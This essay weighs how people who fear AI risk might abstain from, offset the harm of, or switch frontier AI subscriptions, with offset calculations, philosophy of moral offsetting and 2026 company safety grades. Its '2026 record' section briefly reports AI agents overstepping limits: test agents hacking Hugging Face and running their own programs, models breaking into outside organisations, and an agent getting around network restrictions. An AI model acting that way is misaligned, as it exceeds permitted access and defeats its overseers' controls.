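PauseAI's *FAQ* says the group wants to ban more powerful general systems until people can build them safely and control them democratically. Almost all existing AI would remain legal. The group does not consider current models an existential threat, and describes many of its members as gadget lovers involved in AI development. Its suggestions for people who want to help include writing letters, posting flyers, protesting and donating, but not abstaining from chatbots.

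PauseAI also builds tools on language models. Its *Write Email Content*, a test version of an assistant, researches the recipient of a campaigning email and then drafts the text. The page is public but not advertised, and it acknowledges that the assistant would just as readily write to Donald Trump about the need to accelerate AI. PauseAI's website can also use language models to translate its content, according to the description of the site's code. A closed proposal to change that code includes a file named after Claude, of the kind that Anthropic's coding agent reads for background on a project. The file describes the email tool as ready for British volunteers to use in a campaign about Google DeepMind. PauseAI may never have adopted the file, but it suggests that at least one contributor used Claude to help build a tool for opposing frontier companies.

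PauseAI uses language models for text, but an older version of its team list says that its artists work "without using AI art". The list gives no reason, but since the organisation uses AI for text, concern for artists is a more likely reason than fear of extinction. *Using older AI models as a form of boycott*, by a PauseAI sympathiser, goes further than the group and considers using only older versions of ChatGPT to avoid creating demand for new ones.

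Da Rui and Fournes point out in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI US, Elmore's organisation, has separate leadership and a different approach from PauseAI. PauseAI's practice is therefore not evidence of what PauseAI US does.

Stop AI is more confrontational. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that its co-founder Guido Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and that the two bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. In September 2025, Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He addressed his demand to the company's management, directors and employees, and did not mention its customers.

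MIRI wants an international halt to the development of advanced general AI, possibly lasting decades. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* explains that MIRI's staff call for what they think is needed, "no more, no less". By that rule, MIRI has little reason to campaign for people to cancel their AI subscriptions, which would fall far short of a halt. Neither Stop AI nor MIRI appears to have published a policy on its own use of AI, so their staff may abstain or subscribe as they like.

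### Dependence on the tools

People who rely on a company's product may become reluctant to criticise the company. This worry is plausible because some researchers now rely on these products for most of their work. *10 non-boring ways I've used AI in the last month*, written at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, reports that its author and colleagues use AI for basically all their work, for many hours every day.

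There is little evidence that such habits make anyone judge more leniently. The conflicts of interest that people in the field complain about usually involve larger stakes. In *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, the poster regretted that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, probably couldn't support the campaign because of its conflict of interest with Anthropic. That conflict presumably comes from financial and personal ties rather than from subscriptions, which a funder can easily replace.

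A customer's dependence also varies with the type of access. Someone who chats with Claude can switch to ChatGPT in minutes. A team that has built its procedures around Claude Code would need longer, and a researcher who studies Claude's behavior needs access that Anthropic could withdraw. That researcher has the most reason to stay on good terms with the company, but abstaining would end the research. Access guaranteed by law or by a contract that protects critical findings would address the problem better.

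Loss of skill is a more personal reason to abstain. Dyke (2026), in *Why I do not use AI to write Technosphere Earth*, compares having AI write his newsletter to paying someone else to lift weights in the hope of getting stronger. He knows the technology from directing a doctoral training centre where language models drive much of the students' research. Dricot (2026), in *I Don’t Want to Interact With Stochastic Parrots*, argues that writing even a short email turns contradictory impulses into an ordered thought, and that people get worse at it the less they practise. A researcher trying to work out what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned may do much of that thinking by writing.

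Some experimental evidence points the same way. Avaz's *Ko su i za što se zalažu 'AI vegani'?* describes a small study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it showed less brain engagement and had trouble quoting the essays they had just produced. But people naturally remember sentences less well when a chatbot writes them, which is different from losing the ability to write. The study also provides little evidence about experienced researchers who use AI for code.

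A gradual loss of skill would be hard to detect this early. Most of the technical workers in METR's survey had probably learned their trade before they began using AI. The newcomers whom BlueDot Impact advises to code with AI from the start are more at risk, because they may never learn the skills they need to check its code. They could write some code by hand while learning and use agents for routine work later, which would protect their skills with less sacrifice than abstaining.

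The models' errors are a more serious problem for research. The Thing of Things blogger expects to use Claude Code for data analysis but promises to read and understand all the code. An early reader of the blogger's policy doubted this was practical because Claude Code produces so much code. The blogger would rather write the analysis by hand than publish something they don't fully understand. Meeting this standard will use up some of the time that agents save, but researchers who don't meet it may publish errors they didn't notice.

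People who fear that AI systems may deceive their users also have reason to worry about using Claude to help write a test for deception in Claude, because a flaw in the model could affect the test. Repeating the work doesn't necessarily help. The repeated classifications in *Silent Revision* would reveal random mistakes but not a bias that recurred every time. The author's own review of disputed cases was a better safeguard, although it could not catch errors that were the same in every run.

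A researcher can reduce this risk by using another company's model as a check, grading a random sample by hand, or keeping AI away from the parts of a study where a hidden bias would matter most. These methods are imperfect, and two companies' models may make some of the same mistakes. Still, because these methods are available, the risk is a stronger reason to avoid AI for particular tasks than to avoid it altogether.

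### Refusals for other reasons

Most people who publicly refuse AI have concerns other than extinction. Avaz reports that "AI vegans", whose Reddit forum had more than 71,000 members, object mainly to the theft of creative work, the exploitation of workers and the damage to the environment. A post republished by NEPC, an education policy centre, describes conversations at a science-fiction convention with people whose livelihoods AI threatens. In a zine, university librarians Mitchell and Quiñonez defend refusal as a way of asking what the tools automate and whose interests the hype serves. Dricot wants to hear from other people, and refuses to read anything a machine has written for them.

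These objections all support abstaining, but different changes would resolve them. Training only on licensed work would resolve the complaint about theft, and using clean electricity would resolve much of the complaint about emissions. Neither change would reassure someone who fears superintelligence, and clean electricity could make scaling easier if it were also cheaper. Conversely, a small translation model trained on pirated books might violate copyright but add almost nothing to the risk of extinction.

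Bowman rejects the usual arguments about energy, copyright and jobs as reasons for individuals to abstain, partly because he thinks people who make them blame the technology for what the industry does with its power. A safety researcher could disagree with him about all three and still have no reason to avoid frontier models in particular. The same copyright complaint may apply to an old chatbot and a new one, but only sales of the new one help show investors that the next, larger model will be profitable.

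## Paying and donating to offset the harm

Donating to offset a subscription resembles buying carbon offsets for a flight. The user can keep the tool, but it is unclear how large the donation has to be and whether doing good in one place makes up for doing harm in another.

### Ladish's donation

When Ladish subscribed to ChatGPT Plus in March 2023, he expected to spend $480 over two years. He decided to give $240 to MIRI and $240 to GovAI, an AI governance research centre. He chose them quickly. He thought MIRI had a solid record of drawing attention to the risk of extinction and urging companies to be less reckless, and that GovAI's work on regulation might allow more time to solve alignment.

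He had no strong view on ethical offsets in general, but he thought donating was much better than the usual response of contributing to a harm and doing nothing about it. He also wanted to notice the harm, because he thought much of the damage people do comes from losing track of how their actions affect others and how ordinary incentives push them to behave worse.

His other reason was coordination. Each subscriber adds very little to the pace of scaling and so has little reason to stop, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. A public donation is a costly signal, meaning it is expensive enough that people who didn't care would be unlikely to make one. Ladish compared it to being vegetarian, which may not be the most effective way to help animals but shows others that someone takes the problem seriously. He wouldn't think less of people who paid for AI without donating, but he would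 notice if others made similar commitments.

A signal like this achieves little unless other people respond to it. One LessWrong user planned something similar, treating the price of GPT-4 as $40 a month with half going to MIRI, and asked whether to promote the practice. There is little sign that it spread. Dickens gave a lot of money to AI safety in 2024, but when he wrote about the subject in October 2025, he had never donated specifically to offset his Claude subscription.

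When a reader asked Ladish why he was matching his subscription dollar for dollar, he said he had no principled reason. He called the ratio a decent Schelling point, an option people settle on without discussion because it stands out. He doubted that rough calculations of the harm would help much in choosing an amount, though he was interested in arguments that they would.

### Dickens's calculation

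Dickens made such a calculation two and a half years later. He put aside the question of whether offsetting makes moral sense and asked only how much a customer would have to give to AI safety charities for each dollar paid to a frontier company. His method amounts to this formula:

donation per dollar = v × e × C ÷ S

Here v is how much a dollar of revenue adds to a company's valuation, and e is the fraction of its valuation that a company raises from investors and spends. S is the total that all frontier companies spend in a year, and C is what it would cost to offset all the harm this spending causes.

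Dickens saw arguments for both low and high estimates of v, the amount that a dollar of revenue adds to a company's value. Investors are betting on future products, which have little to do with present revenue, so v could be close to zero. But Anthropic raised money in September 2025 at 36 times its revenue, which could mean that each dollar of revenue adds $36 to its value. Dickens settled on 7, the multiple for a typical startup, and attributed the rest of Anthropic's multiple to high hopes for its future products. He estimated e at between 5% and 20%, based on the history of AI companies and general trends among startups.

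He estimated S from the money companies had raised in 2025: $40 billion for OpenAI, $13 billion for Anthropic and perhaps $10 billion for xAI. He assumed that these three accounted for half of all spending and that the money would last 18 months, and arrived at $66 billion for 2026. Those assumptions actually give $84 billion, which would lower his final answer by about a fifth.

C was the hardest to estimate, and Dickens says he has "no clue" what the true figure is. He assumed the safety field spent between $30 million and $100 million a year and that spending 10 to 100 times as much would fully offset the companies' harm. He doubted even 100 times as much would be enough if it all went to alignment research, so he assumed some would go to policy, advocacy and efforts to make the companies spend more on safety.

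To work this out by hand, we can use the geometric mean as the middle value of each range. It suits wide ranges because it is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. It gives 10% for e, $55 million for the safety budget and 32 for the multiplier, so C is about $1.7 billion. A dollar of revenue then adds $7 to the company's valuation and 70 cents to its spending. Multiplying 70 cents by $1.7 billion and dividing by $66 billion gives an offset of a little under 2 cents per dollar, or 37 cents a month for a $20 subscription.

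The probability of extinction cancels out of the formula, as it did in Nanda's ratio argument. But the formula should also include the fee itself. It counts only the money that investors add, and a company can also spend whatever is left of the fee after paying to run the model. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. Adding that to the 70 cents would raise the answer from about 2 cents to 3. The omission matters more as companies depend less on investors, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had a positive adjusted operating income in the same quarter.

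### From 6 cents to 87

Dickens ran the model in Squiggle, a programming language that accepts ranges instead of single numbers and calculates the spread of possible answers. His figures were higher than 2 cents, with a median of 6 cents per dollar and a mean of 87 cents. A small chance of a very high cost can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, a 90% chance that 6 cents is enough and a 10% chance that it takes $8.16 would give the same median and mean.

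Multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce such a lopsided result, because the answer can be many times too low or too high but can never fall below zero. Statisticians often describe this shape with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718.

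Here the mean is 14.5 times the median, so σ would be about 2.3. With that σ, 90% of the possible answers lie between about a tenth of a cent and $2.70, and the highest 5% account for three-quarters of the mean.

The ranges in Dickens's text are much too narrow to produce that spread. If we treat each as a 90% interval and keep v at 7, the median is about 2 cents and the mean is just under 3 cents. His program must therefore have used wider or higher distributions than his text suggests. The difference is most likely in v, where he could see a case for both almost no effect and a very large one.

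He treats the mean as the expected cost, which makes sense when a small chance of great harm matters more than the typical case, but 87 cents may still be more than a donor needs to give. Suppose it is equally likely that 2 cents or $2 would cancel the harm of each dollar spent. The mean cost is $1.01, but a donation of 4 cents would remove twice the harm if 2 cents is enough to cancel it and 2% of the harm if $2 is needed, or about 100% on average. So 4 cents would be enough for a donor who wants to leave the expected risk unchanged, while one who wants to be sure of cancelling the harm would have to give $2. This reason for donating less than the mean applies only to uncertainty about what donations achieve, not to uncertainty about how much harm the subscription does.

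Dickens decided to give an extra $240 a year, a dollar for every dollar he spent on Claude. He chose this ratio, the same as Ladish's, because his model wasn't precise and one to one was a round number. He was still undecided about whether offsetting makes sense.

Stein-Perlman gave a lower estimate in the 2024 discussion of cancelling ChatGPT. He claimed that giving less than $1 to the Long-Term Future Fund would offset giving $20 to OpenAI, and said he would happily press a button that did both, though he noted that he wasn't justifying the belief there. His upper limit of 5 cents per dollar is close to Dickens's median but about a twentieth of Dickens's mean, so the two differ mainly over the unlikely cases where offsetting would be expensive.

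In the discussion that Watts started, a commenter suggested that donating $10 a year to the same fund, or about 4 cents per dollar spent, would more than offset a $20 monthly subscription. When asked why, the commenter admitted to not having thought about it but sketched a method. It treats the subscription as if the company had found a $20 bill on the ground, and assumes that a percentage increase in safety spending cancels an equal percentage increase in capabilities spending. This is Dickens's formula without the investors and with a multiplier of 1 instead of 10 to 100. If safety spending is $1 billion and companies spend $200 billion, the method gives an offset of half a cent per dollar, or $1.20 a year, much less than the $10 the commenter suggested.

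### The calculation with 2026 figures

Dickens's inputs are out of date. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, cites Anthropic's stock-market filing in reporting that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, an annual rate of $70 billion, which is more than Dickens assumed for the whole industry. The table below assumes annual costs of $200 billion for all frontier companies, of which Anthropic would account for about a third.

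For the middle steps, PitchBook lists Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion, its annual recurring revenue as $47 billion, and the total it has raised from investors as $126.8 billion. The valuation is 20.5 times revenue, and the capital raised is 13% of the valuation, so Anthropic has raised $2.70 for each dollar of annual revenue. An additional dollar of revenue probably attracts less, because this figure is an average over the company's history and much of the money came from investors betting on its future.

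There is no good estimate of what the whole safety field spends in 2026. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year can serve as a rough substitute, and it is 10 to 33 times the budget that Dickens assumed.

| Inputs | Extra company spending per $1 paid | Spending by all companies | Cost of cancelling the harm | Donation per $1 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's middle values | $0.70 | $66 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.02 |
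| New company spending only | $0.70 | $200 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.006 |
| New company spending, with harm growing in proportion | $0.70 | $200 billion | $5.2 billion | $0.02 |
| New company spending and a $1 billion safety budget, times 32 | $0.70 | $200 billion | $32 billion | $0.11 |
| The same, with Anthropic's ratio of capital to revenue | $2.70 | $200 billion | $32 billion | $0.43 |

The size of the donation depends most on the cost of cancelling the harm. Raising that cost from $1.7 billion to $32 billion changes the donation by a factor of 18, compared with a factor of three for tripling company spending and four for using Anthropic's capital ratio. Even in the last row, raising the multiplier from 10 to 100 raises the donation from 13 cents to $1.35.

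The larger safety budget also makes the offset more expensive, because Dickens defines the cost of cancelling the harm as a multiple of what the field already spends. Diminishing returns could justify some increase, but probably not one this large. If we instead keep his original dollar range of $300 million to $10 billion, the field's current $1 billion is already more than three times the low end. That would mean safety groups may already be cancelling all the harm the companies do, which few people who fear AI would accept.

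The invented figures from the ratio argument provide another check. They assume that $1 billion of safety work reduces the expected harm from AI by 1%, and that a year of ChatGPT increases it by 4.8 billionths. Each dollar then reduces the harm by a hundredth of a billionth, so offsetting a $240 subscription costs $480. If safety work is a tenth as effective, the cost is $4,800. So a person who thinks safety research accomplishes very little can't expect a cheap offset, even if the harm from one subscription seems small.

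### Whether safety organisations can use the money

All these calculations depend on donations leading to useful work. When Ladish announced his plan, TheoC doubted that they would, and thought a one-to-one donation would certainly not be enough. TheoC believed alignment research was short of ideas, talent and infrastructure much more than money, so extra money would help a frontier company more than it would help alignment researchers.

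In partial support of this, staff at MIRI had told Ladish that they were not heavily constrained by funding, though they believed they could use more. He guessed that GovAI was in a similar position, but Ben Garfinkel of GovAI corrected him the next day. GovAI expected a lack of money to prevent it from hiring people and improving its programmes over the next couple of years. It had not yet secured enough to continue its existing work for that period, though Garfinkel thought it probably would soon.

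TheoC's diagnosis could be true of alignment as a field but not of GovAI, which works on policy. Money and talent are also hard to separate, since organisations use money to hire people and train newcomers. But nobody can quickly buy a good research idea, and a field short of experienced supervisors can absorb only so many newcomers at once.

Recent statements as specific as Garfinkel's are hard to find. The arrival of much larger funders has probably changed what a small donation does. If someone gives to a group that Coefficient Giving would have supported anyway, Coefficient Giving may just spend the same amount elsewhere, and the gift would then achieve about as much as its least promising grant. Sacra lists about $2 billion of donation-matching charges in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts. If a tenth of that reached AI safety groups, they would receive $200 million from a single quarter.

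Small donors may do more good by supporting work that large funders avoid. The person who posted Bregman's case for a boycott believed that ties to Anthropic make Coefficient Giving reluctant to fund a campaign against a frontier company. If so, such a campaign is an obvious candidate for small donations. Small donors could also support individuals doing unusual work. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that giving $100 to Stein-Perlman, who was then tracking the companies' safety practices, would do much more to slow OpenAI down than cancelling a subscription, but wasn't sure that Stein-Perlman needed the money.

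Customers might prefer the company to handle the offset. The commenter who answered Watts imagined a checkbox that would direct a subscriber's whole fee to safety research, and thought there was some chance Anthropic would offer it. Watts said he would pay $20 a month if it did. But a company could honour every request without changing its plans, by counting those fees towards research it was going to fund anyway. Dickens rejected a version of this idea because he saw no strong reason to expect that more revenue would increase a company's total spending on alignment.

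### Giving where it does the most good

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they set aside for others, and many distrust offsets. In *Ethical offsetting is antithetical to EA*, Zabel (2016) argues that offsets direct donors' attention to the harm they personally cause, when they should be looking for the greatest need.

She also thinks donors choose arbitrarily what to make up for. Someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could try to help that cow, or support a charity for cows, for farm animals or for whatever cause does the most good per dollar. The last choice best serves the world but has the least connection to the milk. Most people choose something in between, and Zabel sees no reason to stop there. Much suffering has no human cause, so people who are used to paying for their own damage may overlook it.

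Scott Alexander, a blogger who had helped popularise offsetting, replied that it was neither for nor against effective altruism. He argued that people who give 10% of their income to the most effective charities can spend the rest as they like, and that an offset is at least as good a use of it as ice cream. He also thought the calculation could help people who never pay for the offset, because someone who feels guilty about a hot shower can stop worrying once they find that a hundredth of a cent would repair the damage. Zabel accepted much of this, but still objected to people promoting offsets as a form of effective altruism.

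Subscribers who already consider AI the most important problem avoid part of her objection, because the charity that offsets the subscription may also be the one they think best. For them, it matters whether they would have given the money anyway. If Ladish would have given MIRI and GovAI $480 in any case, calling it an offset changed only the signal it sent. Ladish knew the argument for giving wherever money does the most good and called it "a decently good point", but he defended offsets mainly as a way to coordinate, which depends on other people offsetting too. Someone who thinks malaria nets do more good than AI safety work has to choose between the charity they think does more good and one more closely related to the harm.

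### Whether a donation can make up for a wrong

Even a larger donation may not answer the complicity argument. If paying a reckless company is wrong, someone who pays it and also gives money to its critics might still have done something wrong, as well as something good.

Foerster distinguishes two claims in *Moral Offsetting*. One is that the good act makes the bad act permissible, so subscribing is wrong unless the subscriber also donates. The other is that the good act cancels the blame, so someone who subscribes and donates is no worse a person than someone who does neither, even if subscribing is still wrong. Ladish's wish to recognise that he was contributing to a harm fits the second claim better.

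Foerster also limits what counts as an offset. The bad act must still do harm when paired with the good one, the person must be able to do the good act without the bad one, and they must do the good act in order to offset the bad one. He illustrates the need for the second condition with a man who blocks the only path to five people in danger. You can rescue them only by stepping on his foot, which is plainly permissible if you then rescue them. But the rescue doesn't offset the injury, because you couldn't have rescued them without causing it.

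A researcher who needs Claude to test Claude for deception is in much the same position as the rescuer. The research can't happen without the payment, so its benefits are directly relevant to whether the payment is justified. A donation to GovAI is different, since anyone can make it without subscribing. Foerster gives the example of Jeff, who calculates that donating $200 a year to animal charities prevents as much harm as his meat-eating causes, so he eats meat and donates an extra $200. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT for fun and donates to MIRI resembles Jeff.

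Whether Jeff acts permissibly depends on the moral theory. On one theory, an act is right only if it belongs to the best set of acts available to the person. Jeff could have donated the $200 and also avoided meat, so eating it is still wrong. On another, we compare what he does with what he would otherwise have done. If he would have been a vegetarian and kept the $200, then eating meat and donating is no worse, and he does nothing wrong. This second standard oddly favours people who give only when they have something to make up for, because a generous subscriber who would have donated anyway cannot count the donation as an offset. Foerster notes that philosophers sometimes treat such results as a reason to reject a theory.

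A theory that requires only that people do enough good over their whole lives can also allow offsets. Kantian ethics arguably can't, because it forbids treating people merely as a means, and treating one person well doesn't change how we treated another.

Philosophers who write about carbon offsets have raised a further problem for the view that benefiting some people can make up for harming others. Either a large enough donation can make up for any wrong, including murder, or there is a sharp line between the wrongs that money can offset and those it can't, and it is hard to say where that line would fall. Few people would be troubled by an offset for a $20 subscription, but the same reasoning seems to excuse an engineer who builds the next frontier model and gives most of a large salary to MIRI.

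### Removing a tonne and reducing a risk

Carbon offsets look more respectable than Jeff's donation partly because some of them leave no harm to make up for. If a passenger's flight emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and the passenger pays for a machine to remove a tonne from the air, the atmosphere ends up much as it would have been without the flight. Zabel makes an exception for this case because carbon dioxide molecules are interchangeable. Vacchablogga's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) also distinguishes the two practices, and under Foerster's conditions the passenger isn't morally offsetting anything if no harm remains.

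Barry and Cullity (2021) conclude that it is sometimes permissible to pair an act that creates an excessive risk with another that reduces risk by the same amount. Berkey (2024) explains in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* that Barry and Cullity distinguish sequestering, which takes one's own carbon back out of the air, from forestalling, which prevents emissions that would have happened elsewhere. They think that sequestering often makes the original emission permissible and that forestalling typically doesn't. Berkey doubts that the difference matters so much.

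Offsetting harm from AI is unlike sequestering carbon. After Ladish's donation, OpenAI still had his $480 and could spend it on training. A refund would be the closest equivalent to removing the carbon, and persuading another customer to cancel would be like forestalling emissions. Funding research on regulation is even less like sequestering, because it doesn't reduce the company's resources and instead tries to lower the danger in another way.

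Still, restoring the original level of risk may be enough. In *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, Byrne imagines a gunslinger who is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, with four bullets in an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's chance of dying from one-half to two-thirds, although the gunslinger is still the one who would kill him. Subscribers are a little like Annie, since they make someone else's dangerous activity slightly more dangerous. Now suppose that Annie also removes one bullet. Ben's risk is back to one-half, and his only remaining complaint against her seems to be that she could have removed the bullet without swapping the gun.

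Annie's correction works because it protects the person she endangered. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson argues that carbon offsets generally fail to do this. As Berkey summarises his view in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, an offset protects different people from those the emissions put at risk, so the money would be better given to a highly effective charity. Barry and Cullity reply in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* that an act can change who suffers harm without worsening anyone's prospects beforehand. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) adds that if an offset meets even some of our duties to the particular people we endanger, we have a stronger reason to pay for it than to support a more effective charity.

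Stefánsson's problem largely doesn't arise with extinction risk, because a catastrophe that kills everyone threatens the same people whether a subscription makes it more likely or a donation makes it less likely. If the donation lowers the risk as much as the subscription raises it, everyone alive has the same chance of survival as before. In this respect, an AI offset could be fairer than a carbon offset that protects strangers on another continent instead of the people the emissions harm.

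But Annie can count bullets and a passenger can measure carbon, while subscribers have only estimates, which range from less than a cent to more than a dollar for each dollar spent. *Carbon Offsetting* argues that even for carbon, emitting and offsetting is never equivalent to not emitting. A subscriber can allow for some of the uncertainty by giving more than the best estimate. On a $20 monthly plan, matching the fee, as Ladish did, costs $240 a year and is well above most of the figures in the table. A safety group with a $50,000 API bill would need another $50,000 to do the same. If it is short of money, it would probably reduce the risk more by spending that sum on its own research.

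## Changing provider and joining a boycott

An offset leaves the subscriber's money with the company they object to, while changing provider moves it to another company and still gives them a frontier model to work with. Several people who cancelled ChatGPT in 2024 switched provider, and in 2026 a mass campaign urged others to do the same. Whether switching makes AI less dangerous depends on how much better the new company is and whether enough people leave for the loss to matter to the old one.

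### A protest meant for recruits

In June 2024 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, cancelled his OpenAI subscription. He objected to OpenAI's threat to confiscate departing employees' equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He also accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, of repeatedly lying about important topics. McCluskey wanted to hold AI companies to a higher standard than ordinary companies because they may become unusually powerful. Stein-Perlman's advice to use the most powerful tools available was a response to McCluskey's post.

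McCluskey thought a boycott of subscriptions would attract too little attention to influence OpenAI. He hoped instead to discourage good researchers from working there until the company clearly reformed, for example by firing Altman. He thought a few researchers refusing to join could decide whether OpenAI led the field in five years or was a distant third. He also said potential employees had a selfish reason to hesitate, because equity is valuable only if the company treats its holders fairly. Since OpenAI's equity has an unusual form, he said they should ask how much of any future profit would reach them.

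This aim makes one person's boycott easier to understand, since a good researcher is worth far more to a frontier company than $240 a year. But a recruit would probably care more about McCluskey's reasons than about his cancellation, and he could have published them without cancelling. Nobody seems to have measured whether posts like his affected where researchers chose to work.

McCluskey was unsure whether xAI, Elon Musk's company, was serious enough to deserve a boycott. He thought parts of Google probably deserved one, but he encouraged good researchers to join Google DeepMind, partly because he had heard Aubrey de Grey praise the character of its head, Demis Hassabis. A LessWrong reader who searched briefly for that praise found only an interview in which de Grey mentioned that the two keep in touch. McCluskey thought Anthropic was a good deal more ethical than OpenAI and felt comfortable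 paying for Claude, but he said his evidence was too weak to say more.

### Paying a more careful company

If one frontier company is more careful than another, moving a subscription to it rewards it for that care. The company gains money, and its rivals learn that customers notice how they behave. The more careful company can also use its position to publish safety research, argue for regulation and show that a cautious company can make a profit.

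The objection to switching to a more careful company is that it is building the same thing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. In a statement reproduced in RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. On his account, Anthropic's concern for safety is part of its reason for racing. If so, more revenue for Anthropic could also push OpenAI and Google to move faster to keep up.

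Whether to switch from OpenAI to Anthropic is a separate question from whether to pay either company. Suppose that a dollar of revenue adds *a* to the danger if Anthropic receives it and *o* if OpenAI does. Moving a dollar from OpenAI to Anthropic reduces the danger whenever *a* is smaller than *o*. Paying Anthropic is safer than paying nobody only if *a* is negative, meaning that the world is safer when Anthropic grows. For someone who thinks that Anthropic is the better of the two but that every dollar it receives does harm, switching is better than staying, but the work that Claude makes possible still has to justify the remaining harm.

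The effects of paying a provider can also outlast its good reputation. In a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter defended paying for ChatGPT because OpenAI gave more attention to safety than one should expect of a large corporation. The commenter advised readers to "reward people for being directionally correct". About a year later, forum members were cancelling because they no longer believed OpenAI was so attentive to safety, but their earlier payments had already helped it grow.

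The companies' relative sizes have changed too. In 2024, someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude was helping a much smaller competitor, but Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI.

### The record of 2026

The most systematic comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. A panel of seven, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give them. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

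| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is small, but it probably doesn't come from a single enthusiastic reviewer. Almost three of the seven reviewers would have had to grade Anthropic a full letter lower to close the gap. Anthropic did best on sharing information and on governance. On existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for controlling highly advanced systems and its research on the problem, it got the same grade as OpenAI. So people who fear extinction have less reason to switch than people who care most about openness.

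Anthropic also weakened the promise that had most distinguished it. *Do not accept*, a campaign website, quotes the September 2023 policy in which Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. For a customer who left OpenAI because it couldn't be trusted to keep its word, the dropped commitment counts against Anthropic too.

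Later incidents make the ranking less certain. According to *Do not accept*, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in hacking Hugging Face, which stores and distributes AI models, in July and ran their own programs there. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. No comparable breach by a Google model seems to be public, which could mean that Google had fewer incidents or disclosed fewer.

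Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it paused more in September after another agent got around its network restrictions. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses show that a frontier company can pause some work without waiting for its rivals, even after dropping a promise to do so. But the pauses were short, and each company decided when to resume.

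Other evidence of Anthropic's restraint is mixed. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, which cost it more than publishing a policy would. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. When asked about the strike, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the system had been used. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic also refused to submit a new model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

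By this standard, leaving xAI for any of the top three is an easy decision. The case for moving from OpenAI or Google to Anthropic is weaker and could change with the next incident. One reader of McCluskey's post thought the public shouldn't have to guess which developer was most responsible, and preferred writing to politicians in support of regulation such as SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of large models.

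### Older models, open weights and free accounts

A customer can also reduce support for all frontier companies, for example by using only older models, as the PauseAI sympathiser mentioned earlier proposed. Demand for an old model gives a company less reason to think that customers will pay for a more powerful one. But a subscriber pays the same flat fee for either, so the company loses no revenue. The choice would influence the company only if its managers noticed the pattern in their usage figures and guessed the reason.

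A LessWrong commenter advised people to use OpenAI's models through its API instead of a monthly subscription, because an ordinary amount of chat costs far less that way. Another reader kept the subscription because the web version could run code and read uploaded PDFs. The advice also fails for people who use coding agents heavily, because they would pay OpenAI more through the API. Willison's 52 minutes with Codex would have cost more there than a month of the $20 plan.

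Someone who runs an open-weight model at home pays nothing to its developer, though the model's popularity can still help the developer raise capital and hire staff. Someone who rents the same model on another company's computers pays that company instead of the developer. QuitGPT, the 2026 campaign against ChatGPT, recommends open-weight models first to people who really need a chatbot, ahead of Claude and Gemini. However, the developers' safety records are poor. DeepSeek and Mistral, both known for open-weight models, failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, and Z.ai and Alibaba barely passed.

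A developer's poor safety grades matter less for many research purposes. Someone who studies how deception arises inside a network needs access to the parameters, and the developer's weak safety policy doesn't invalidate the experiment. Someone who wants the best coding agent may lose much more by switching providers.

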